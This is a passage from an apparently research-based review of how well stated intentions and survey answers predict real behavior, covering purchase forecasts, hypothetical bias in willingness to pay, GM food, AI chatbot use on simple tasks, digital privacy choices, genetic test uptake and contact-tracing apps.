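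Suppose 100 people in 1,000 tick the top box, 300 tick "probably would buy" and 600 tick one of the other three. If 75%, 25% and 2% of the people in these groups bought earlier products, the forecast is 75 plus 75 plus 12 buyers, or about 16% of the sample. Counting everyone who gave a positive answer would have produced 40%. Discounting each answer separately keeps the difference between a firm yes and a vague one, which dividing the number of yeses by five would lose. The farmers' answers show why the discounts should come from data. A forecaster who assumed that each step up the scale added equally to the chance of acting would have been wrong about every step but the last.

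Juster's scale of purchase probabilities has 11 points, each with a verbal label and a number, from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". The average answer is itself a forecast, so the scale needs no table of past purchases, though a company that has one can use it to correct the average.

Both methods work better for some products than for others. *When do purchase intentions predict sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 2007) compared the results of many earlier studies. Intentions were more closely related to purchases for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for things people buy often, and over short periods than over long ones. The relationship was also stronger when the question named a brand or model instead of a whole category, when respondents compared several products, and when the outcome was the share of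 people who tried the product rather than its total sales.

Ajzen and Fishbein's matching principle would predict the advantages of naming a brand and of a short period. The weakness for new products is a bigger problem, because companies need surveys most when they have no sales figures. New products also lack the history that the discounts depend on, so forecasters have to borrow rates from products that may only look similar.

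### Asking what people expect to do

Because a behavioral expectation takes obstacles into account, it should predict behavior better than an intention does wherever obstacles matter. Mahardika, Thomas and colleagues tested this in *Experience and Facilitating Conditions as Impediments to Consumers' New Technology Adoption* with 255 members of a US online panel who had never installed an app for reading two-dimensional barcodes. They asked 120 about their intention to adopt one and the other 135 about their expectation of doing so. They later offered everyone the app and recorded use by asking people to scan a coupon and type in the number it contained.

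Expectation correlated with use at .73 and intention at .62. The difference was larger among people who had only read about barcodes (.71 versus .53) and almost vanished among those who had created some (.75 versus .73). This fits the idea that inexperienced people overlook obstacles unless the question prompts them to consider what will really happen. But the difference among inexperienced people was only weakly significant, even in a one-sided test.

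One of the three intention items, "I predict I will adopt", is effectively a measure of expectation, so the intention and expectation scales may be more alike than their names. The Norwegian question was also closer to a measure of expectation than of intention, because it asked farmers how *likely* they were to apply, yet their answers were still about three times too high.

### What being asked does to behavior

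All of these studies observe people who have already been questioned, and this can affect the results in a way that better wording cannot fix. Answering a question about a future purchase may make people more likely to remember their intention and act on it. People who were not asked are freer to follow a passing mood or a special offer. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz call this effect "self-generated validity" because the survey helps create the link between intention and behavior that it is supposed to measure.

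To estimate its size, they needed to know the intentions of people they had not asked. They surveyed only one of two comparable groups of customers and worked out how intentions in that group varied with customers' characteristics and past behavior. They then used that pattern to predict an intention for everyone in both groups, and correlated the predicted intentions with what each group bought.

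"Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?" compared surveyed and unsurveyed people among customers of a French online grocer and in two large US samples, one for cars and one for personal computers. On average, the correlation between predicted purchase intention and later buying was 58% greater among the people surveyed. At the grocer, each extra point of predicted intention on a five-point scale was associated with €52.71 more profit per customer in the surveyed group, but only €23.95 more in the unsurveyed group.

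Politeness or a warmer feeling toward the company cannot easily explain this, because answering the survey increased purchases among customers with positive intentions and reduced them among customers with negative intentions. This widened the gap between the two groups, making the survey look better at ranking customers than it would be for people who never took it.

Discounting stated intentions using purchase rates from earlier surveys does not remove the error, because answering those surveys also affected what people bought. If 75% of the people who ticked the top box bought the product, some of them bought it because they had ticked the box, and the rate among similar people in the wider market will be lower. When most intentions are positive, the forecast of total sales will be too high. Companies may also spend too much on customers who say they are keen, and ignore lukewarm ones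 who are more likely to buy than their answers suggest.

Nobody has shown that the 58% figure holds outside these three cases. If it applied to Sheeran's average correlation of .53, the correlation among people who weren't surveyed would be about .34, and intention would explain 11% of the variance in behavior instead of 28%. Researchers can check this by also observing the behavior of a comparable group that wasn't surveyed. Neither the Norwegian farmer study nor the L'viv study had such a group.

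## Experiments comparing imagined and real choices

People who intend to do something differ from other people in many ways. A Norwegian farmer who meant to claim the cover crop subsidy may also have had better land for it, and researchers who only follow farmers over time cannot fully separate the effects of intention and land. Experimenters can separate such effects by assigning people to groups at random and changing one thing. Some strengthen one group's intentions and measure how much more that group does than a comparison group. Others have one group make an imaginary choice and another make the same choice with real money or a real product.

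### Changing the intention

Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments of the first type in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* In each one, a treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions, and the experimenters compared their later behavior with that of a control group. On average, the treatments raised intention by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention and 64% on behavior.

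Sheeran and Webb cite this result to show that a good predictor of behavior is not always a good way to change it. But the correlations in prospective studies imply a drop of about this size. With a correlation of .53, a group whose intentions are 0.66 standard deviations stronger should score about 0.35 standard deviations higher on the behavior (0.66 × .53). The match may be partly luck, because the two figures come from different sets of studies and a treatment may also change behavior directly, for example by teaching a skill. Still, the experiments give no sign that prospective studies greatly exaggerate the effect of intentions.

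A shift of 0.36 standard deviations increases rare acts proportionally more than common ones. If 1% of a control group does something, moving the whole bell curve by that much raises the figure to about 2.5%, though a bell curve may describe very rare behavior poorly.

### How much people overstate what they would pay

Hypothetical bias is the difference between the choices people make when nothing is at stake and the choices they make when the consequences are real. Economists have mostly measured it in money. They became especially interested after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a price on damage to Alaska's coast and wildlife. Clean coastline has no market price, so the obvious method was to ask people what it was worth to them.

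To test answers about imagined purchases, researchers use goods they can sell and a procedure in which nobody gains by misstating a good's value. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) describe one such procedure, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. A participant names the highest price they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the participant must buy at the drawn price. Otherwise they cannot buy. Suppose a mug is worth €6 to someone. If they name €8, they may have to pay €7 for it, and if they name €4, they may miss the chance to buy it for €5, so €6 is their safest answer. In the imagined version, participants name a price but no sale follows.

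Estimates of how much people overstate what they would pay range from about a fifth to threefold, depending largely on which experiments researchers include. In 2001, List and Gallet put the overstatement at about threefold. Murphy, Allen and colleagues reanalyzed their data in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* and found that some results depended on two extreme values from a single study, which had used different procedures for the imaginary and real choices. They then pooled 83 comparisons that used the same procedure for both. The median ratio of imaginary to real payment was 1.35, but a few very large ratios, one of them 25, raised the average to 2.60.

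Later estimates also depend on what people were valuing. For ordinary consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstated what they would pay by an average of 21% across 77 studies. Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, included environmental and health goods, such as conservation schemes and mosquito nets, and found that imaginary payments were 1.79 times as high as real ones. In studies that counted how many people would pay, the odds of saying yes were 2.37 times the odds of paying. At that ratio, if 20% of people really pay, about 37% say they will. Kanya and colleagues warn that many of the imaginary and real surveys also differed in design, so not all of the gap comes from whether the payment was real.

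The gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay grows with the price. Murphy and colleagues estimate that people who say they would pay $10 are about right, while people who say $32.50 would actually pay about half that. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more overstatement for expensive products, and suggest that people forget their budgets when no money will change hands. The meta-analyses often disagree on other points. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when the same people made both the imagined and the real choices, while Schmidt and Bijmolt found more. Murphy and colleagues also suspected that students exaggerate more than other people, but *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), which pooled 131 studies, found students no less reliable.

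The amounts people say they would pay are much better for ranking goods than for predicting what people actually pay. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the hypothetical amount alone explained 83% of the variation in the real amount (both on a logarithmic scale). But a survey that correctly ranks a bicycle above a mug in value may still be poor at identifying who will buy the bicycle.

The real choices may not be entirely realistic either. Hu, who co-wrote the 131-study analysis, points out that participants often know someone is watching them, and that a classroom set up as a shop differs from a real shop. If people spend more freely in these settings than they would at home, the true overstatement is larger than the measured one.

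### Remedies for hypothetical bias

Researchers have tried several methods to bring imagined choices closer to real ones. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) gives Penn and Hu's estimates for three of them. When no method was used, imagined spending was almost twice real spending.

| Remedy | What the researcher does | Average reduction in the gap |
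|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Warns people that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, and asks them not to | 41% |
| Consequentiality | Stresses that honest answers are important and valuable | 95% |
| Certainty follow-up | Asks people how sure they are of their answer, and adjusts for doubt | 99% |

In a certainty follow-up, people who say yes choose between "definitely sure" and "probably sure", or rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Researchers typically count an unsure yes as a no. Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2009), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, report that both versions of the follow-up have succeeded in removing the bias.

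The difficulty is choosing how certain respondents must be before they are counted as buyers. Suppose 40 people in 100 say they would buy a lamp, and 20 people in a similar group of 100 really buy it. If 25 of the 40 rate their certainty at 8 or above, 20 at 9 or above and 12 at 10, then a cutoff of 9 forecasts the right number of buyers. A cutoff of 8 gives too many and a cutoff of 10 too few. But the researcher knows that 9 is best only because the second group had a chance to buy the lamp. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, confirm that the method works better than cheap talk and can remove the bias completely, but can also overcorrect. They call for more tests against real payments. An average reduction of 99% may therefore include some studies that corrected too little and others that corrected too much.

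The evidence for cheap talk is weaker. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, reviewed 172 articles and found that most did not publish the script respondents saw, which makes it hard to tell why the technique works in some studies and not in others.

These remedies would be hard to apply to misuse. People answer more carefully when they believe their answers matter, but someone admitting they might commit a crime needs to believe nothing will happen as a result. All three remedies were also designed to correct overstatement, but not everyone overstates.

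### Opposing a food and buying it anyway

In the early 2000s, 89% of French people opposed the presence of genetically modified (GM) food in their diet, according to Ruffieux (2005) in *Consumers behaviours when confronted with GMOs in food*. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004), in *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?*, tested what people would do as shoppers. They measured how much 97 consumers, recruited to match the French population, would pay for foods that differed only in their GM content. They found that 35% were unwilling to buy the GM products, 42% would buy them if they were cheap enough, and 23% were indifferent or preferred them.

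If 89% of the French public opposed GM food and 65% were willing to buy it, at least 54% were both. The experiment had only 97 participants, so the share of the public who would refuse to buy it could easily be ten points higher or lower than measured, but not close to 89%.

The poll and the experiment differed in specificity as well as stakes. The poll measured approval of GM ingredients in food generally, while the experiment concerned a particular product at a particular price, so by the matching principle the poll should have been a poor guide to purchases. A shopper can also consistently want a ban on GM ingredients and buy the cheaper packet while they are still allowed. A university release by Tally describes a companion experiment in which the same team tested whether consumers don't care about GM foods or just don't read the labels.

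Differences between the questions cannot explain every such result. The Fish Site's *Consumers More Likely to Choose GM if Benefits Clear* reports on research that compared people's survey answers about *buying* GM food with sales of GM-labelled produce at fruit stalls. More people bought it than had said they would. Refusing in a survey has no consequences, as was true for LaPiere's hotel owners, and may look principled, but a shopper who refuses at the stall has to pay more or go without.

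### Predicted and actual use of AI on simple tasks

People may also underestimate how often they will use a technology that is readily available. For *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 tasks that almost anyone could finish within five minutes. Half were easy, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming a synonym for "enjoy". The other half were harder versions, such as adding seven numbers or naming five synonyms.

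One sample saw the tasks without having to do them, and answered this question about each: "If you need to complete the task, how would you prefer to complete it?" The choices were to do it independently or with the help of an AI model. A separate sample of 498 US adults did four tasks each, with an optional chatbot just below the answer box. The researchers counted anyone who typed at least one prompt as having used AI on that task.

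| Tasks | Said they would prefer AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 38% |
| Difficult | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

The gap was widest on the tasks where AI seemed least necessary. On five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% of people said in advance that they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it. Almost nobody expected to ask a chatbot for another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. The overall gap remained when Yu and colleagues excluded participants who used AI on all four of their tasks (17.5%) or on none (20.7%).

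Yu and colleagues used separate samples for the imagined and real choices because people who have just said they would work alone may feel obliged to do so. This avoids a problem Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz found in purchase surveys, where answering the question changed what people bought. However, the study can measure only the gap between the overall rates of imagined and real AI use. It cannot show whether the people who chose AI in advance were the ones who would have used it, or whether any particular person misjudged themselves.

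Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate their own use of AI, but two features of the question make that less certain. It asked what people would *prefer*, and someone may prefer to do a sum unaided while knowing that they will probably use AI. It also allowed only two answers. By Manski's bounds, if 33% choose AI, actual use could be anywhere from about 17% to 67% without anyone making a mistake. Even the five extreme tasks barely exceed the bounds. When 2.3% choose AI, actual use can be as high as 51%, and the 54% figure comes from only about 80 people. But the bounds could explain that figure only if nearly everyone thought they were about as likely to ask a chatbot for a synonym as to think of one, so some misjudgment is more plausible.

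In a second experiment, the researchers decided at random who used AI. People expected it to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. On easy tasks it made them 10 seconds slower, mostly because writing a prompt takes time. This overestimate helps to explain why so many people used a chatbot for trivial questions. It cannot explain why the first sample, who stated their preferences in advance, said they would not. They also expected AI to save time, which if anything should have made them choose it more often.

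The more likely reason is that the chatbot was right in front of the people doing the tasks. In a third experiment, some participants had to use AI on two tasks and others had to work alone. When both groups could then choose, the first used AI on 44.5% of tasks and the second on 27.7%. One participant explained, "I used AI because it was there." People imagining a task may not account for the open chat window or the habit that forms after two uses.

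The setting limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. Participants were paid to take part online and lost little by answering carelessly. Some participants typed a prompt out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had, and the researchers counted these prompts as use. Usage logs are better evidence of AI use in daily life than 24 invented tasks.

### What students said about privacy and what they chose

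In fall 2014, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered each of its 4,494 undergraduates $100 in bitcoin to encourage use of the digital currency on campus. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, used the giveaway to compare what 3,108 of the students said about privacy with what they did. As they signed up, students rated how much they cared whether their peers, the government or the company running their digital wallet (a program for storing and spending bitcoin) could track their transactions. They then chose one of four wallets.

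No wallet was best for every kind of privacy. Bank-like wallets hid transactions from the public but revealed them to the company, and potentially to the government. Electrum, an open-source wallet that doesn't rely on a company, did the reverse.

| Privacy from | Students who rated it highly | Students who chose a wallet that maximized it |
|---|---|---|
| Peers or the public | 38% | 71% |
| The wallet company | 55% | 22% |
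| The government | 42% | 9% |

The order of the choices is almost the opposite of the order of the ratings. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the bank-like wallets had a mobile app and could easily convert bitcoin to dollars. A student could care about privacy from the government and still care more about convenience. The ratings also fail the matching test because they measured how important privacy was, not which wallet the student intended to choose. The table alone doesn't prove that anyone acted against their own wishes.

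The randomized parts of the experiment provide stronger evidence. Athey and colleagues listed the four wallets in random order. When a bank-like wallet was listed first, 78% of students chose one, compared with 65% otherwise. For Electrum, the figures were 12% and 8%. The order swayed students who had rated privacy highly about as much as everyone else, although the layout of a page should not change their privacy preferences. Showing half the students a comparison of the wallets' strengths and weaknesses only slightly reduced the effect of the order.

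The researchers also asked students for the email addresses of five friends, without offering a reward. Nearly everyone gave at least one real address, while about 6% protected their friends by giving only invalid ones. Half the students then received a second request, for three friends' addresses, with a free pizza to share as a reward. Among this half, the share giving only invalid addresses fell from 5% to 2.5%.

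A third test produced the opposite of what the researchers expected. Half the students read extra text about how encryption keeps messages private. The encryption protected only the message in which students sent their wallet address to the organizers, not their later transactions. Students who read the text were 3.8 percentage points more likely to link their wallet to a bank account, which makes transactions easier for the government to trace. Athey and colleagues suggest that the text gave students a false sense of safety, though they describe this evidence as only suggestive.

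Athey and colleagues offer two interpretations and do not choose between them. Students may really want privacy but be led away from it by small rewards, inconvenience and reassuring words, in which case they may need more protection. Or they may say they want privacy because saying so requires nothing of them, in which case their choices are better evidence of what they want. Under either interpretation, the ratings forecast their choices poorly. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, concludes that giving people more information does not make them less likely to go against their stated preferences.

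### Why imagined choices err high or low

When people imagine a choice, they can overlook things that would affect the real one. In most willingness-to-pay experiments, they overlook a cost, such as having less money for other things, so they overstate how much they would pay. The error is small when the cost is small or familiar. For example, Murphy and colleagues mention a 1987 study in which imagined and real prices for a pint of strawberries matched. In the AI experiment, people probably overlooked how convenient AI would be, so they understated their use.

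Respondents also tend to give whichever answer makes them look better, since a hypothetical choice has no consequences for them. They can overstate how much they would pay to protect wildlife, because they will not have to spend the money, and understate their willingness to accept GM food or give away friends' email addresses, because they can take a principled position without having to act on it.

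Apart from shame, what people fail to picture could bias their answers about a harmful act in either direction. Asked whether they would send a scam message, people may say yes too often because they have not pictured finding victims, collecting the money or being caught, or no too often because they have not pictured being short of money with a capable chatbot already open. None of the experiments here involved serious harm, so they cannot show which error is larger. They do suggest that this depends on how much effort the tool leaves to the user, since people exaggerated most about expensive goods and underestimated most when the technology was free and directly in front of them.

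## Genetic tests and health apps: surveys before launch and uptake after

In several cases, researchers asked people whether they would use a new genetic test or health app, and clinics, laboratories and app stores later counted how many did. These decisions often matter more than buying a mug or asking a chatbot for a synonym. The people counted were usually not the people surveyed, so most of these cases show level error but reveal little about ranking.

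### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder that usually begins in middle age. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene that causes it. Since 1986, some healthy people at risk have been able to learn whether they are likely to develop the disease. A direct test of the gene, available since 1993, gives a nearly certain answer.

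In an early survey of 155 people at 50% risk of Huntington's disease, 63.2% said they would take a predictive test even if no specific treatment was available. Actual uptake has been much lower. *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016) estimates from the records of all 23 UK testing centers that 17.4% of adults at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014. *The new genetics* (Marteau and Croyle, 1998) puts uptake at about 10%. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* reports that as many as 90% of people with an affected parent choose not to find out.

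If 63.2% of people say yes, Manski's bounds imply that uptake should be at least 31.6%. Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers count the people at risk. The UK has no complete register of them, so Baig and colleagues started from the number of adults with the disease, assumed 4.2 people at 50% risk for each one, and added those who became eligible later. That gives 8,382 tests among roughly 48,000 people. Many of the 48,000 may not know that a relative has the disease, whereas everyone in the survey knew. But uptake among people who did know would reach 31.6% only if about 45% of those at risk were unaware that a relative has the disease.

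Uptake figures can vary widely depending on how researchers count the people at risk. The UK researchers had earlier reported 18% uptake after only four years of testing, because they used a lower estimate of how common the disease was and left out people who became at risk during the study. A Slovenian study reported 44.7%, partly because it counted only at-risk people identified through registries and medical records.

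The answers of people who said no were apparently more reliable. *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study* (Langston, Johnston et al., 2008) cites research from 1993 in which some people who intended to take the Huntington's test did not, but nobody without that intention took it. It concludes that intentions can "very accurately identify those who will definitely not take a test". "Definitely" is too strong, because even if 50 people said no and none took the test, the true rate among such people could still be as high as about 6%. A no is probably more reliable than a yes here because taking the test requires finding a clinic, attending counseling and returning for the result, while avoiding it requires no action.

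Respondents were reminded in the question that the disease was untreatable, yet the lack of treatment is one of the main reasons people give for declining the test. HealthDay (2019) reports on a survey of 733 people at risk who had chosen not to learn their status. Two-thirds cited the lack of an effective treatment, and the same share cited being unable to undo the knowledge. Fewer mentioned the length or burden of the testing process.

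Wexler (1992), in *The Tiresias complex*, offers a possible explanation for why people find it easier to want the test than to take it. Wexler directed the testing program at Columbia University and had talked with more than 100 people at risk and their relatives. Those who came for testing all hoped for good news. They could describe exactly what they would do if they did not have the gene, but were less certain what they would do if they did. A survey respondent who mostly pictures the good result will find the test more attractive than someone who is about to learn their result.

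The early test was also harder to take than respondents may have imagined. It tracked genetic markers near the gene, so relatives had to give blood and have neurological exams, and the result had a 2% to 4% chance of being wrong. For some families it could give no useful answer. Wexler reported that these drawbacks put people off and thought demand might well rise once a direct test existed. She also suspected that for some people the uncertainty was a respectable excuse for not wanting to know.

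The UK records support the second explanation. From 1994 to 1998, just after the direct test arrived, centers carried out an average of 535 tests a year on adults at 50% risk. The average fell to 362 a year from 1999 to 2014. If the old test's drawbacks had been the main obstacle, far more than a sixth of the people at risk should have taken the better test over two decades.

According to Wexler, reports from testing centers suggested that people changed their lives less than they had expected after getting their results, whether the news was good or bad. Those who learned that they had the gene tended not to make the changes they had planned.

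### Tests with results people can act on

Some harmful variants of the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A woman who knows she carries one can have more frequent scans, or surgery to reduce her risk. Craufurd, Binchy and Evans (1997), in *Uptake and impact of predictive testing*, write that several surveys had suggested very high demand for BRCA1 testing, as they had for Huntington's testing, and that demand fell short in both cases. Of 70 people at risk in five families, 52.9% took the BRCA1 test.

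This shortfall needs much less explanation. Even if all 70 had said yes beforehand, their answers could have been honest and accurate with uptake anywhere from 50% to 100%.

Marteau and Croyle argue that uptake depends heavily on whether doctors can do anything about the result. Their comparison covers predictive tests for three inherited conditions as of 1998:

| Condition | Treatment or prevention | Approximate uptake |
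|---|---|---|
| Huntington's disease | None | 10% |
| Breast cancer | Some | 50% |
| Familial adenomatous polyposis, which causes bowel cancer | Effective | 80% |

The conditions differ in other ways, but a forecaster who knew only how useful each result was would have ranked the three tests correctly by uptake. More recent evidence suggests that uptake for inherited cancers as a group has stayed near the middle of the three figures. Morrish, Snowsill and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences for Genetic Testing to Predict the Risk of Developing Hereditary Cancer*, cite an estimate of 50% among people at risk. Those who decline mention distrust of the results, fear of discrimination by insurers and a belief that the test will not improve their health.

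Personal experience of the disease does not always increase demand for testing. Craufurd and colleagues found that people with an affected mother or sister were less likely to take the test than people whose risk came through an unaffected father. They suggest that traumatic memories of the disease may affect attitudes to testing.

Two studies of cancer risk followed individuals, so they can show how well people's answers predicted which of them were more likely to act. *Patient and Clinician Decision Support to Increase Genetic Counseling* (Kukafka, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at New York clinics that enrolled women whose family history made them eligible for BRCA testing. Of the 187 women analyzed, 49 had taken a test within 24 months, according to their medical records. Women who said at six months that they had decided on testing had three times the odds of having been tested,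 after adjustment for age, knowledge, attitudes and several other factors.

If 20% of the other women took the test, tripled odds would mean that about 43% of the women who had decided on it did so, not 60%. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with an odds ratio from 1.06 to 8.53. And 20 of the 49 women had their test in the first six months, so some may have reported their decision after carrying it out, which would make the answers look more predictive than they were.

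In the same trial, attitude predicted testing less well than intention did. At the start, 59% of the women had a positive attitude to genetic testing, but age and race or ethnicity were the only baseline characteristics associated with later testing.

The other study offered a test for lung cancer risk to smokers who had a relative with the disease. Of those who had said they "definitely would" take it, 45% did, compared with 26% of the rest. *A Survey of UK Public Interest in Internet-Based Personal Genome Testing* (Cherkas, Harris and colleagues, 2010) reports these figures and describes hypothetical interest as only a modest predictor. A forecaster who counted only the "definite" group would have missed many of the people who took the test. The Huntington's refusals were much firmer, perhaps because "the rest" here included people who thought they probably would take the test.

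### The effort of enrolling

People may want a test and still not do what is needed to get it. Marteau and Croyle describe programs that offered the public screening for gene variants that can cause cystic fibrosis, a serious lung disease, in their children. Fewer than 10% of people invited by letter came forward, but uptake was much higher when someone offered the test in person and could do it immediately. A survey about the test alone would have given the same forecast for both methods. Marteau and Croyle add that the methods with the highest uptake may produce less informed decisions.

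Even free services take effort to use. Kukafka and colleagues mention a study in which low-income women with a relevant family history could have a free genetic counseling session if they scheduled it themselves, and only 4.5% did.

Newborn sequencing, which reads much or all of a baby's DNA to look for disease risks, shows the same problem. *Parents are interested in newborn genomic testing during the early postpartum period* (Waisbren, Bäck and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 514 parents in the hospital within two days of the birth. It found that 46% were very or extremely interested in genomic testing for their baby and another 37% were somewhat interested.

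*Parental interest in genomic sequencing of newborns* (Genetti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the BabySeq Project, a US trial, then approached 3,860 families to offer sequencing. About 10% came to an information session with a genetic counselor, and about two-thirds of those enrolled, or roughly 7% of the families approached. If everyone in the 46% had meant yes, uptake should have been at least 23%.

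BabySeq was a randomized trial that sequenced only some babies' DNA, so parents had to agree to take part in research and might get no sequence in return. Of 1,760 families who gave a reason for declining, 58% were not interested in research of any kind. Among families who considered it, the most common objection before the session was the inconvenience of taking part. Those who declined after the session more often worried about privacy and insurance, or about uncertain and unwelcome results. A survey about genetics might have found these later concerns, but most families had dropped out before the session for more practical reasons.

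### Price and the personal genome test

In autumn 2008, a year after companies began selling genome tests online, Cherkas and colleagues surveyed 4,050 members of a UK register of twins. Of these, 13% had heard of such tests. After reading that customers send saliva to a company, which estimates their risk of about 20 common diseases, respondents said how likely they were to order a test if it were free and if it were £250, roughly the price at the time.

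| | Very likely | Fairly likely | Undecided | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At £250 | 2% | 3% | 12% | 83% |
| Free | 30% | 18% | 22% | 30% |

Interest in the test was 48% when it was free and 5% when it cost £250. A forecaster who asked about the test without mentioning a price could not have known which figure the answers would be closer to.

Nobody gave the twins a free test, so the best comparison is the Multiplex Initiative in the United States, which offered about 2,000 healthy adults free tests of their genetic susceptibility to eight common conditions. After an educational session, 14% got tested. When 48% of a group say yes, Manski's bounds on uptake are 24% and 74%, so 14% is well below the minimum.

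Cherkas and colleagues warn that this comparison is suggestive at best. The Americans were 25 to 40 years old and belonged to a private health care organization, while the twins had an average age of 56 and 89% were women. Age probably does not explain the gap, since twins under 50 were more interested in a free test than older ones (55% versus 45%). The educational session is a more likely explanation, because it took time and may have taught people how little they could learn from the results. The twins had read only a brief description, which Cherkas and colleagues intended to resemble what an online customer would see.

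The wording of the answers also matters, because some people who answered "fairly likely" may have put their chance below 50%, the threshold that the bounds assume. If only those who answered "very likely" count as saying yes, the minimum falls to 15%, almost exactly the actual uptake. The gap could therefore come mostly from treating mild interest as a plan.

Some researchers use discrete choice experiments instead of general questions about interest. Respondents repeatedly choose between two imaginary tests that differ in features such as price, accuracy or waiting time. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature matters and can also predict uptake. Morrish and colleagues reviewed seven such studies of hereditary cancer tests and found that people consistently valued a test's effectiveness, while the importance of cost varied. Only three of the seven let respondents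 turn down both tests. The other four can help predict which test people would prefer, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many would take one.

Uptake can also grow long after a survey. *Trends in awareness and uptake of genetic testing* (Naaseh, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a US government survey in which 21.4% of adults reported having had a genetic test by 2020 and 35.6% by 2022. The share who had heard of genetic tests rose from 36.6% in 2011 to 81.7% in 2022. Low early sales therefore do not prove that people who expressed interest were wrong about what they would do, particularly if nobody asked them when they would act.

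But the 2022 figure includes ancestry tests and tests during pregnancy, not just the kind of test the twins read about. When Naaseh and colleagues counted only health-related tests, the figure for adults aged 18 to 34 was 8.0%. Some of the jump between 2020 and 2022 may come from a change in the questionnaire. The later version listed prenatal carrier tests and personal trait tests by name and gave explanations and examples of companies, which could have reminded people of tests they had forgotten or had not thought of as genetic.

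Surveys about embryo screening have a different weakness, because they ask most people to imagine a situation they will never face. Some fertility companies calculate genetic scores that estimate an embryo's chance of various diseases or traits, so that parents can choose which embryo to implant. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked Americans to imagine they were already using in vitro fertilization (IVF) and could have the screening free. About 38% said they were more likely than not to use it to improve a child's chances of getting into a top college.

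IVF accounted for about 2.6% of US births in 2023. If 38% of those parents had used the scores, they would have accounted for about 1% of all births. Companies have sold the scores to patients since 2019, but official US fertility statistics do not show how many have bought them. The 38% may be a reasonable guide to how many IVF patients would accept the scores for free, but it is not an estimate of the share of Americans who will screen their embryos.

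### Contact-tracing apps

In 2020, many governments released smartphone apps to slow the spread of COVID-19. Phones running these apps exchanged codes by Bluetooth when close together. If a user later tested positive and reported it, the app warned people whose phones had been nearby for long enough. The apps could find more contacts if more people used them, so governments wanted to know in advance how many people would use them.

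Altmann, Milsom and colleagues (2020), in *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, surveyed about 6,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US during the first wave of the pandemic. About three-quarters said they would definitely or probably install a contact-tracing app. By Manski's bounds, at least 37.5% of people like them should have installed one.

| Place | Launch of national app | Approximate share of population | What the share measures |
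|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | June 2020 | 30% | Downloads by the end of 2020 |
| England and Wales | September 2020 | 28% | Regular users in late 2020 |
| Italy | June 2020 | 17% | Downloads by the end of 2020 |
| France | June 2020 | 4% | Downloads by October 2020 |
| United States | None | | Some states released their own apps |

Downloads overstate use, because some people install an app twice, delete it or never switch it on. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) gives a more informative figure for England and Wales, estimating that about 16.5 million people used the app regularly. The population figures include children, but the survey covered adults. If nearly all the users were adults, about 35% of adults in England and Wales used the app, just short of the minimum. Counting only adults would still leave France's figure far below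 it.

Survey answers were not much better at predicting which countries would have higher uptake. German respondents were somewhat less willing to install an app than French or Italian respondents, yet more Germans downloaded one.

The bounds also assume that no single event changes everyone's behavior, but several things changed between the survey and the launches. Altmann and colleagues ran their survey when hospitals were filling up and much of Europe was in lockdown. By June, when three of the apps came out, cases in those countries had fallen sharply and the threat must have seemed less urgent. The app for England and Wales did not come out until late September, because the British government abandoned its first design after a trial on the Isle of Wight.

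The apps also differed from what people had imagined. France chose a system that sent data to a central server instead of the one Apple and Google had built into their phones. As a result, the French app worked poorly on iPhones and privacy became a more prominent issue. Altmann and colleagues had found that the main reasons for not wanting an app were distrust of government and worries about privacy and hacking. The survey therefore identified an obstacle that mattered later, but it could not show how much that obstacle would matter for a particular design. In September 2020 the French prime minister, Jean Castex, admitted on television that he had not downloaded the app.

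Most evidence on who used contact tracing apps comes from surveys, because many of the apps had privacy protections that prevented researchers from identifying users. In *Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app* (2021), Munzert, Selb and colleagues instead observed use of Germany's official app among members of an online panel who had agreed to have tracking software on their phones. People at higher risk of severe illness were more likely to use the app, but people at higher risk of exposure to the virus were less likely to. A count of downloads would not have shown that the app was missing many of the people who could have spread the disease.

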